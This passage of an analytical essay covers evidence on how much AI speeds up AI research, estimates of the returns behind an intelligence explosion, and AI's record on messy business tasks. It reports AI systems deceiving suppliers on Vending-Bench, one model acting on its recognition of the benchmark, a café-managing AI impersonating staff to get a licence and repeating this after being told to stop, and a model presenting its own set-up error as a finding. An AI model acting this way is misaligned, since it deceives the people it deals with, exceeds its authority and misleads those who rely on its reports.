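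A third design avoids some of these problems by giving everyone the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on November 30, gave participants eight hours of active working time to make a training script run faster. It randomly assigned each person one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

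A gain of 1.8 over another strong model within one year is large. It can't come from people choosing extra tasks that suit AI, because everyone had the same task. But making a script run faster is close to the ideal job for AI because it has an exact score and quick feedback, so the gain over a researcher's whole working week is probably smaller.

The 2025 trial is still a useful warning about polls. The programmers in it overstated their speed by a factor of one and a half, and correcting for an error of that size would lower an answer of 12 to eight. Only a much larger error would lower the October results to the levels critics propose, and nobody has shown that such an error exists at Anthropic or ruled it out.

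### What Anthropic has counted

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives other internal figures. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that employees merged into the company's codebase. In the second quarter, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity and not quality.

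Eight times as much code would make research less than eight times as fast, even if every added line were as useful as the old ones. Suppose coding and everything else each count for half of a researcher's output, in the same kind of formula as before, and AI helps only with the coding. Eight times the code then gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. Some of the new code is also work nobody would have done by hand. Anthropic's example is a batch of more than 800 fixes by Claude that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but they did not save the company four years, because no one would have spent that long on them.

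Anthropic regularly gives its models code that trains a small AI and asks them to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

In another experiment, agents based on Claude studied how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000 in computing costs. They designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-size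 models.

The evidence about judgment is thinner. Anthropic took 129 moments from real sessions, each just before a researcher went in an unhelpful direction, showed its models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged Opus 4.5's answer better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64%. Because the researchers' choices were all mistakes, they were easier than usual to improve on. The rise between the two models is better evidence, because both faced the same moments, but it is only 13 points and the judge was itself a version of Claude.

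These results agree with what METR heard in its interviews. AI has become very fast at carrying out research, but people still choose most of the goals. Anthropic argues that this could speed up progress even if AI never develops good research taste, since most advances come from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it.

### What researchers would give up for AI

Asking people what they would trade for AI may produce more careful answers than asking how many times faster it makes them, because it makes them think about AI's value. Tadepalli uses such trades to argue that the reported uplifts are implausible. He had earlier used a sevenfold uplift to show that AI's help alone could account for most of Anthropic's acceleration, but he now thinks the implications of that number are "insane". It would mean that a company whose researchers worked seven times as fast with AI would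 rather fire 98% of them, or lose 91% of its experiment compute, than give up its AI models.

The compute figure follows from Greenblatt's formula. Cutting compute by a factor of K cuts research output by a factor of K^0.45, which cancels an uplift of seven when K^0.45 equals 7^0.55. K is then about 11, a loss of 91% of compute. The staffing figure makes sense if speed counts for more than headcount, so that doubling everyone's speed is worth as much as quadrupling the staff. Seven times the speed is then worth 49 times the staff, so a company could lose all but one in 49 employees. By the same reasoning, a company with the uplift of 12 from the October polls could lose more than 99% of its staff.

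OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use the company's best AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli reports that the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its headcount. Under the same formulas, both answers imply a labor uplift of about 1.3, which would speed up overall progress by only 10 to 12%. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be slightly higher.

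This is the best evidence against the polls, but it measures something different. OpenAI asked how its best models compared with GPT-5.2, which was already a strong coding assistant, while the Slack polls were about AI's total effect on people's work. If GPT-5.2 alone gave an uplift of 1.5, for example, the total would be about two, still far below seven. The survey also covered a different company, whose researchers may be getting less from AI than Anthropic's.

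People may also find it hard to picture losing 40% of their colleagues, so their answers to that question could be as unreliable as their answers about speed. Tadepalli's explanation for the high poll numbers is still persuasive. He wrote his review of METR's report in eight hours and thinks it would have taken a full working week without AI, a fivefold gain. He might well have reported "5x" in a poll, although he knows that most of his work did not speed up that much. He also doubts that people who answer "12x" would say they had become 1,100% more productive.

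### More computing power for experiments

METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but a company also uses chips for experiments before a big training run. The derivation above assumed that this experiment compute stayed on its old trend, which Tadepalli thinks is very unlikely. More productive researchers can each use more computing power, so it would be "crazy" for Anthropic not to give it to them.

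Even a moderate increase in experiment compute would change the result a lot. If Anthropic doubled its compute relative to the trend, C would be 2 and overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast without any help from AI. The labor uplift needed to double the pace of progress would then fall from 5.3 to about three. If experiment compute rose in proportion to the labor uplift, an uplift of 2.5 would be enough, whatever the value of α.

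Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, calculates that AI's share of the acceleration is less than half in the proportional case, compared with METR's guess of 80%. The argument also makes METR's main finding easier to accept, because progress could have doubled without researchers working ten times as fast.

Nobody outside Anthropic can check how much its experiment compute grew. The check that Anthropic dropped concerned capabilities and safety, so it might not have shown this either. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had good reason to increase experiment compute, but the company may have had too few chips to do so.

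The credit is also hard to divide. If Anthropic moved chips to experiments *because* AI had made its researchers more productive, then AI indirectly caused that part of the speed-up too, and METR's 80% and Tadepalli's figure of under half could describe the same events. The distinction still matters for forecasting, because AI's help with research can grow with every new model, while a company will eventually run out of chips to move from other uses to experiments. A forecaster who credits the whole speed-up to AI's direct help with research may therefore overestimate how long it will last.

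### Google DeepMind's return

Tadepalli also points to competition among AI companies. Many people, including him, had stopped counting Google DeepMind among the leaders because they expected OpenAI and Anthropic to use their better internal models to pull further ahead. Then DeepMind released new Gemini models that did very well on benchmarks. Google's results on automating research look more like OpenAI's than like what METR describes at Anthropic. Tadepalli asks how a company with weaker internal models caught up if AI's help were decisive.

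He concedes that DeepMind may still be behind in the models it has not released. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford making a similar point, that companies have more powerful models than the public can see and the acceleration shows up only when those are included. DeepMind may also have sped up its own research with AI. If every leading company gets a similar speedup, their ranking need not change. DeepMind's return is thus a good reason to doubt that whoever leads in AI research will quickly leave everyone else behind, but it is much weaker evidence about how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic.

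The public evidence for an acceleration at Anthropic is stronger than the evidence for any particular labor uplift. An uplift between two and five, together with more experiment compute, would fit METR's estimate and rely less on the polls. An uplift of ten or more is possible, but only if compute stayed near its trend and employees judge their own speed much better than the programmers of 2025 did.

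### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic has its own reason to estimate the acceleration, because its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will handle dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute this to AI automating research rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

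Anthropic's evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research was thin at first. Its February 2026 risk report relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In a review that May, METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion, and objected to the survey's size and how Anthropic had framed the questions.

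Anthropic's public risk report of August acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The private version gave a central estimate just below two, Brinsa writes. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and said that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

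In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra interpreted METR's main assessment, published the same day, to mean that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by November.

The comparison is inexact because METR measured the new pace against an average from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas Anthropic's policy refers to the *fastest* sustained rate before AI made much difference. If Anthropic's progress was slow between those dates, it could now be twice as fast as METR's baseline and still fall short of the policy's threshold. The condition about causes is also harder to judge if Tadepalli is right about experiment compute.

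At the start of November, Anthropic wrote in documents for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, five days after METR published its assessment, the company said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The policy covers expected as well as observed acceleration, so Anthropic could declare the threshold met without agreeing that AI had already doubled its rate of progress.

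## Whether self-improvement would keep accelerating

AI could double the pace of its own development once without ever doubling it again. For an intelligence explosion, the gains from better AI researchers must keep outpacing the growing difficulty of finding improvements. The usual test is whether they would do so once AI does all the research, even if the supply of chips stopped growing.

### Harder ideas

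Economists have studied this growing difficulty in other fields. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors, 2020) examined the returns to research across the economy. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) draws on that work to make the point that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress takes an ever larger research effort. AI researchers have used up easy ideas too, since each can be discovered only once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the examples of deleting duplicate text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

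This doesn't settle the question for AI, because better AI adds to the supply of AI researchers in a way that better wheat never added to the supply of agricultural researchers. Returns can also stay high while ideas get harder to find. Eth and Davidson report that each doubling of cumulative spending on chip research halved the cost of computing about five to seven times. They think these figures may be somewhat too high, because larger factories and experience in making chips also lowered the cost.

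### The parameter r

Eth and Davidson express the balance between the two effects as a single number, *r*, which is how many times software doubles in quality for each doubling of cumulative research effort (all the research ever done on it). Quality doubles when a change adds as much to AI's research output as running twice as many copies would.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. The time each doubling takes then follows in a few steps:

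1. One doubling of software takes 1/r doublings of cumulative effort, so the total ever done has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. Each software doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before.
3. The researchers are themselves software, so they now get through twice as much work in the same time.
4. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long as the one before.

When r is 1, this ratio is 1 and progress continues at a constant exponential rate. When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and when r is below 1, each takes more. The table shows the resulting dates if AI takes over all the research on January 1, 2028, and the first doubling takes six months.

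| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | 2 doublings (4 times better) | 5 doublings (32 times) | 10 doublings (1,024 times) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | November 2028 | May 2029 | August 2029 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | December 2028 | January 2030 | February 2031 |
| 1 | 1 | January 2029 | July 2030 | January 2033 |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | March 2029 | December 2032 | September 2054 |

The fastest and slowest paths are only about four months apart after two doublings, but 25 years apart after ten. A company that had just automated its research would therefore learn little about r from its first year of results, especially because it could not measure software quality precisely.

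The initial speed matters as well as r. As an illustration, Eth and Davidson assume the first doubling takes one month, because a company could run far more automated researchers than it has human ones. Every doubling then takes a sixth as long as it would if the first took six months. Even with an r of 0.7, software would improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year. They consider this roughly comparable to the yearly progress of leading systems in 2025, including the gains from new chips. Progress would fade after that, but the AI would already be very capable by then.

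If r stayed constant at any value above 1, the formula would predict infinitely good software by September 2029 for an r of 2, or by August 2032 for an r of 1.2. That won't happen, because there is a limit to how good software can get on a fixed set of chips, and r has to fall toward zero as software approaches it. Eth and Davidson see no good reason to expect the limit to lie just above human ability. The first fully automated researchers will probably take far more computation to train than a human brain uses growing up, which leaves a lot of room for improvement.

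### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. If software efficiency doubles every nine months while research effort doubles every twelve, r is 12/9, or about 1.3. Eth and Davidson collect estimates for several fields, mostly from Epoch AI, and Tadepalli adds newer ones.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
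|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
| Computer vision (three estimates) | 1.2 to 1.4 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Reinforcement learning (amount of data needed) | 1.6 | Not given |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 | Not given |
| Linear programming, a method of optimization | 1.1 | Not given |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| AI models, mainly the cost of running them (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

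Most central estimates are above 1, but most ranges also include values below 1. Several estimates measure how much computation it takes to train a system, while the number of automated researchers depends on how much it takes to run one. Counts of staff or published authors stand in for research effort, but they miss changes in how good the researchers are.

The most serious weakness is that computing power was growing quickly during the periods these studies cover. If new chips made many of the discoveries possible, r would be lower with the chips held fixed. Eth and Davidson first put r at 1 to 4, after raising the estimate to account for new abilities and for improvements made after the main training. They then cut it to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for fixed hardware. At 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so their range includes both progress that soon slows down and progress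 that accelerates explosively.

Tadepalli's estimate is the most recent and the closest to what the argument needs. He puts the growth in AI models' efficiency at about 2.5-fold a year and the growth in leading companies' staff at about 2.4-fold, which gives an r of 1.07. At that value, progress would accelerate only slowly. Each doubling would take 96% as long as the last, so it would take about fifteen doublings for the pace to double. If the first took six months, that would be more than five years. The 1.07 figure relies on an average of several measures of efficiency. The only one that tracks running costs directly would give an r of about 1.36, but it comes from a small set of open models over a short period.

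### Many weak researchers or a few good ones

The definition of r treats better researchers and more researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He therefore separates *efficiency*, the research output AI gets from each chip on tasks it can already do, from *capability*, the share of research tasks it can do at all.

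In his model, an explosion needs enough progress in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks almost instantly, and progress is then limited by the tasks people still have to do. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same chips over more and more tasks. The returns to efficiency and capability both have to exceed 1. His figure of 1.07 is the return to efficiency, and the return to capability is 3.45.

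He derives the capability figure from METR's time horizons by assuming that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. Each doubling of the horizon then automates about 60% of the work left to people. The assumption is bold, because AI fails about half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon, and METR's tasks come with clear instructions. But the figure could fall by two-thirds and still pass the test, so he considers efficiency the likelier obstacle.

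Tadepalli also drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy and come from the past. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than knowing all the other inputs combined. AI companies could do much to settle the question by publishing that rate.

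### What the November evidence says about each stage

METR's measurements at Anthropic came after most of this work. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) asks what they imply for each stage of the loop in which better AI supplies more research labor, more labor adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better AI.

Davidson changed his mind most about the supply of labor. Taken at face value, METR's findings imply that AI added a great deal of research labor while capability scores rose only about as much as they would have in two years at the old pace. He had expected such a modest rise in capability to add much less labor. This conclusion is only as reliable as the estimates of labor uplift behind it, which range from less than twofold to twelvefold.

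Davidson changed his mind only slightly about whether extra labor produces extra research. Progress roughly doubled although training compute grew no faster than before, which counts against the view that more labor barely helps without more chips. He finds it more plausible that a shortage of computing power would stop the speed-up at several times today's pace, but a doubling is too small to test this.

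The last stage, from research effort to better AI, also looks a bit stronger to him. Part of the speed-up that METR does not credit to AI may have come from progress becoming easier, so the same effort achieved more.

A sceptic who accepts that progress sped up but denies that AI supplied the labor has to believe either that research effort became more productive or that hiring or computing power for experiments grew faster than before. Tadepalli's argument about experiment compute is a version of the second explanation. If he is right, we can infer less from the November evidence about the strength of the self-improvement loop. Davidson calls the evidence for accelerating progress definite but not overwhelming, and writes that "it could still go either way". He is less confident of an explosion than the AI Futures Project is. He adds that automating AI research would make progress much faster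 even if the pace then stayed constant.

### Naam's shortfall

Naam's claim that the loop needs to be five to ten times as strong puts its present strength at 0.1 to 0.2, if a strength of 1 is just enough for it to sustain itself. He points to data from OpenAI as a sign of how weak it is, and his chart of the loop's strength credits a model from the Elasticity Institute, to which Cunningham and all his co-authors belong. Their model multiplies three quantities:

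loop strength = return to research × research effort gained per point of capability × capability points gained from better algorithms

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research, which is close to r, at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both seem to have grown about threefold a year. Making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient adds roughly 6.5 capability points, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index. With these values, the self-improvement loop sustains itself if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15%.

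Nobody has measured that middle quantity well. Claude gained 16 points between February 2025 and the middle of 2026, and Anthropic's staff reported working four times as fast. If all of that speedup counted as research effort, each point added about 9%, and the loop's strength was a little under 0.6 of the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and labor is only part of research effort, so the true strength was probably lower. Even so, their rough result is much closer to the threshold than Naam's.

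The same paper suggests estimating the middle quantity from the share of research spending that goes to running AI, a figure no company publishes. With the paper's other values, a share of one-tenth would give a loop five to ten times too weak, the same gap as Naam's. If running AI took up all the spending, the loop's strength would be between about 1 and 2. The gap should therefore shrink as companies hand more research to AI, and this may be happening quickly. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. The loop could be weak today and r could still be above 1 later, because r describes research that AI does alone.

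METR's later report bears on the size of Naam's gap. A loop too weak to sustain itself still amplifies the progress that comes from hiring people and buying chips. Cunningham and colleagues' equations imply that a loop of strength G multiplies the steady pace of progress by 1/(1 − G). At Naam's 0.1 to 0.2, AI would be speeding up progress by only 11 to 25%. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI multiplies the pace of progress at Anthropic by 1.7, which corresponds to a strength of about 0.4.

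If they are right, Naam's figure is two to four times too low for Anthropic, but the loop would still have to become more than twice as strong to sustain itself. The formula assumes a steady state, and a sudden rise in research effort can speed up progress temporarily before ideas get harder to find, so the loop's real strength may be below 0.4. Experiment compute could also account for some of the 1.7. The pace could therefore double even if the loop would fade once the company stopped adding people and chips. Both Naam's opponents and Cunningham's team expect the loop to get stronger as AI improves, and for a date such as 2027, how fast it strengthens matters more than how strong it is now.

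### Computing power for experiments

Tadepalli's model counts only the chips that run the automated researchers, not the chips they need for experiments. A shortage of chips for experiments could limit an explosion even when r looks high enough. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

How much this matters depends on the *elasticity of substitution* between labor and computing power, which measures how easily one can replace the other. An elasticity of zero means that research needs the two in fixed proportions, so extra labor can't make up for a shortage of computing power. The Cobb-Douglas formula that Cotra and Greenblatt used for Anthropic assumes an elasticity of 1. The table shows how much research output grows if experiment compute stays fixed and the two inputs start out equally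 important.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labor | 1,000 times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No gain | No gain |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times the output | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 266 times |

At an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of AI labor could more than double research output. A small difference in elasticity that barely affects output with ten times the labor can determine whether there is an explosion with a thousand times as much.

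In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity from data on AI companies' research compute and wages. In their main model, labor and compute substitute for each other easily, so a shortage of chips would not necessarily stop an explosion. In another model, which accounts for the growing size of companies' frontier experiments, the elasticity is near zero. The same data support opposite conclusions, depending on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their measures of compute and wages are limited, and the later paper they wrote with Cunningham calls the findings inconclusive. They propose randomized trials that would give research teams different amounts of labor and computing power.

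The November evidence helps a little. Cotra estimated that algorithms at Anthropic were improving two to three times as fast as before, which is at or above the most that an elasticity of 0.5 would allow. That estimate is hard to reconcile with an elasticity that low if experiment compute stayed on its old trend, but Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic moved many more chips to experiments, which would remove the conflict.

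Eth and Davidson answer the compute objection by arguing that automated researchers could get more out of each experiment. With abundant labor, a company can check every design for bugs before running it, stop a run as soon as the answer is clear, and analyze every result in depth. Better algorithms also reduce the computation each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Small experiments can also be informative. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computation. Some kinds of work, such as improving the software around a model, need few chips.

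These are good reasons to expect an elasticity above zero, but several of the savings can't be repeated forever. For example, a company can remove the bugs from its experiments only once. Eth and Davidson concede that the experiments may also have to grow with the models, because tests on a model the size of GPT-3 might reveal very little if the best system were the size of a GPT-12.

Some improvements may not work at all at a small scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Gundlach and co-authors in which training algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at a small scale. In the extreme case, better algorithms would help only while training compute was growing, so progress would stop soon after compute stopped growing. Past progress would then have depended on rising compute much more than the estimates of r allow for. Davidson thinks METR's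 report offers almost no evidence about this possibility.

Companies will keep buying chips. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* treats software improvement as only one of three feedback loops that could drive an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues model a wider loop in which better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data. Progress could therefore keep accelerating even if r were below 1, but each round would have to wait for companies to build and install hardware, which is much slower than copying software.

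### The length of each round

Improving software also takes time, since training a leading model can occupy a large data center for months. Eth and Davidson think this would delay an explosion rather than prevent it, because a company could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. If the first run took two months and each later run took 10% less time than the one before, any number of runs would fit into twenty months. The company would have to give up some quality in each new model to finish it sooner.

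In practice, rounds of self-improvement can't keep getting shorter. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) proves that if a round has a minimum length, capability can't become infinite by any fixed date, however much AI improves in each round. This rules out the infinite values in the simple formula, but capability can still grow faster than any exponential, so an explosion large enough to matter remains possible. If each round took at least a month, for example, there would be at most twelve in a year, but each could bring a larger gain than the last.

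## From automated research to ordinary work and the economy

If AI takes over AI research and the feedback loop holds, one company will have a system that is superhuman at one job. The forecasts for 2027 go much further. In the November forecast by Lifland and colleagues, the top-expert-dominating AI that could arrive before 2028 would be able to automate all white-collar work. AI would first have to learn jobs that have little in common with AI research. For society to change soon afterwards, people would also have to use that AI in their work.

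### Why messy work could lag

The head of a company has to decide which problems deserve attention, and may not learn for months, if ever, whether a decision was right. Wiblin thinks this kind of messiness is the strongest argument for a late date. A laboratory can have a model attempt a coding problem ten thousand times overnight, but it can't open ten thousand cafés to see which menu sells, and a bad café may take a year to fail. The information a model would need about such work is also outside the laboratory, in shops, law firms and hospitals, which is the bottleneck Tadepalli described.

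People who expect a short gap reply that automated researchers would work on this problem. A person can learn to run a café by working in one, so the need for ten thousand cafés must come from today's training methods rather than the job itself. Automated researchers would develop better methods, and could also build simulated workplaces for AI to practice in.

The reply is convincing about the number of examples needed, but less so about the time spent waiting for results. If a decision takes six months to show its results, a model that can learn from ten outcomes still has to wait six months for them, unless somebody has already recorded similar ones. A simulation avoids the wait only if it resembles the real workplace, and checking that requires real data. On this reasoning, messy work would push the forecast dates back by months or years, depending on how many rounds of real experience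 AI needs.

The AI Futures Project allows for some of this, though its adjustments are small and are guesses. Its model assumes that data improves in step with algorithms. In the project's August update, Lifland guesses that treating data separately would lengthen the timelines a bit, at least where synthetic data can't fully replace real data. His co-author Brendan Halstead gave a 25% chance that unknown steps, which have to happen one after another, would prevent the transition from an Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI from taking less than six months.

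### Office tasks and a simulated business

OpenAI's GDPval is the tidiest of several tests of how AI does outside the laboratory. People with at least 14 years of experience designed tasks from 44 professions, including real-estate broker and personal financial advisor, and graders compare AI's answers with human ones. In September 2025 the best models outperformed people on about 40% of the tasks. Wiblin reports that by July 2026 graders preferred the human answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time.

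AI has replaced the human graders used in 2025, and people might rate the models' answers lower. But less than a year earlier, the AI graders still preferred the human answers, so the models did improve. A bigger limitation is that somebody has already decided what the task is and what a good answer should contain, and making those decisions is often the hard part of an office job.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* tests a whole job in simulation. A model gets $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco, and its score is its bank balance after a simulated year. It has to find suppliers, haggle with them by email, set prices and keep the machine stocked. Some suppliers try to cheat it, others go out of business, and customers demand refunds. One run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

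GPT-6 Astra holds the highest published average, $15,515. The benchmark's creators think a good human player could make over $60,000. The best score has been rising by $822 a month, and at that pace it would take another four and a half years to reach $60,000. Wiblin's rougher figures, about $1,000 in mid-2025 and $10,000 in mid-2026, would also fit tenfold growth a year, which would bring the score to $60,000 in seven months. Andon Labs finds that a straight line fits its data well, so the slower estimate has more support.

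The score reflects more than business skill. A model can score well by talking suppliers into handing over stock for almost nothing, and Wiblin notes that some recent models earn less because their makers trained them to behave more ethically. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), all three models deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories, and GPT-6 Sol, which ranked second to Astra, kept goods it had not paid for.

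Claude Fable 5.2, one of the two models at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, ranked only twelfth. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that the model recognized the benchmark and recalled details from the paper about it. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It also placed orders too small for wholesale prices and bargained weakly. Its rank is hard to interpret because a model that suspects it is being tested may do better or worse in a real business.

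AA-Briefcase also tests office work, but with much longer assignments. Each represents about a month of work in a field such as product management or industry strategy, with thousands of disorganized files and colleagues who want different things. When the test came out around the start of July, Fable did best, but it met every requirement of a task only about 3% of the time.

A model can meet most of a task's requirements and still score low under all-or-nothing grading. Suppose each task has twenty requirements and a model meets each one independently with the same probability. If it completes 3% of the tasks, it meets each requirement about 84% of the time. At 95% on each, it would complete 36% of the tasks, and at 99% it would complete 82%. A score of 3% could therefore rise quickly, though the last few points of reliability may be the hardest to gain.

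The Remote Labor Index tests AI on freelance projects that clients have already paid for, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare the AI's work with a professional's and decide whether a paying client would accept it. When the index came out, the best AI agent automated 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Fable 5, about twice the figure for Claude Opus 4.8. The newer models also had better supporting software, so the improvement isn't due to the models alone.

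Epoch AI also tried to automate its own staff's jobs, giving six models 11 tasks that ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards that Epoch applies to its employees. They did better at coding and data analysis than at work that called for judgment.

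When GPT-6 Astra was asked to carry out a pilot experiment, it allowed the models it was testing too little text, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. An experienced researcher would have suspected the set-up first. Mistakes like this could slow the automation of AI research, since that job has messy parts too. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also fell short in Hong's later test.

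### A shop and a café

AI has done worse in real businesses. The AI Village is a project that gives models practical goals. Its agents got 23 people to attend an event in a San Francisco park and raised $2,000 for charity. They used to lose track of what they were doing and now mostly spend too long planning.

Andon Labs has put AI in charge of a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. The AI managers order supplies, deal with the authorities and hire people to do the physical work.

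The café's AI manager, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona started in mid-April with a budget of $21,000. It arranged electricity and internet, advertised for baristas and got a permit for outdoor seating. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and on some days failed to order bread in time. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the limit on how much text the model can process at once. When an old order falls outside that limit, Mona has no record of placing it.

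Mona also made up the café's floor plan for the seating application and posed as an Andon Labs employee to try to get an alcohol license. After someone caught it and told it to stop, it tried again under a different employee's name.

A Stockholm café run by an AI called Mona took in about $5,700 in its first four weeks but only about $4,700 over the next month or so. By then it had roughly $2,000 left in the bank, and in November it was still losing money. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days running the AI costs at least as much as the café takes in.

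Luna, the Claude-based manager of the San Francisco shop, handles the daily routine fairly well but does almost no long-term strategic planning. The shop's balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 over the first three months, mostly because of rent. AI managers can also be slow to act on obvious problems. *Kom för sent till jobbet* (Habbe, 2026) describes one that fired a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after people reminded it of the shop's rules.

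Many cafés with human owners fail too, and Andon Labs has no human-run shop with the same budget and lease to compare with its own. A loss is therefore weak evidence that AI manages worse than a typical beginner. The kinds of mistakes the AI made are better evidence, because few beginners would forget last week's orders.

In a newer experiment, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google think up businesses and run them online. The 15 businesses listed had made 12 sales in total, and each had lost between $18 and $503. Because the businesses are online, rent can't explain the losses, although new businesses often lose money at first.

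### Whether the gap is closing

AI is clearly getting better at messy work. Wiblin says it has gone from "catastrophic failure to mere failure". He thinks nobody knows whether it is improving faster or slower at messy work than at well-specified tasks, and that this is one of the most important open questions in forecasting AI's effects on society.

Well-specified and messier work have no common scale, so which one AI has improved at more depends on how the gain is measured. On GDPval, which tests well-specified work, AI went from winning about 40% of comparisons to winning roughly 95%. On the Remote Labor Index, which tests messier work, its score rose from 2.5% to 15.8%. GDPval's gain was about four times as large in percentage points (55 against 13), but the Remote Labor Index score grew sixfold while GDPval's little more than doubled.

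One way to avoid this problem is to measure how long AI takes to go from human level on a clean test to human level on a messy version of the same job. So far, AI has reached both levels on very few jobs. In one case, Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first attempt, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. AI still fails to design a clear, uncluttered graphic in Epoch's style, and the time until it succeeds would be one such measurement.

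For the near-term forecasts, the gap between AI's performance at coding and at other office work matters more than the scores themselves. If the gap closes as quickly as coding improved, a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 could plausibly lead to AI that can do any office job a year or two later. If the gap is widening, AI companies could automate their own work years before anyone else's.

### What revenue can show

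Todd calls revenue his favorite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. Customers pay for whatever mix of clean and messy work AI can do. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, then at an annualized rate of eightfold in early 2026. By May, Anthropic's annualized revenue (its latest month's revenue times twelve) was $47 billion. It was also selling AI for more than it cost to run, so selling at a loss doesn't explain the growth.

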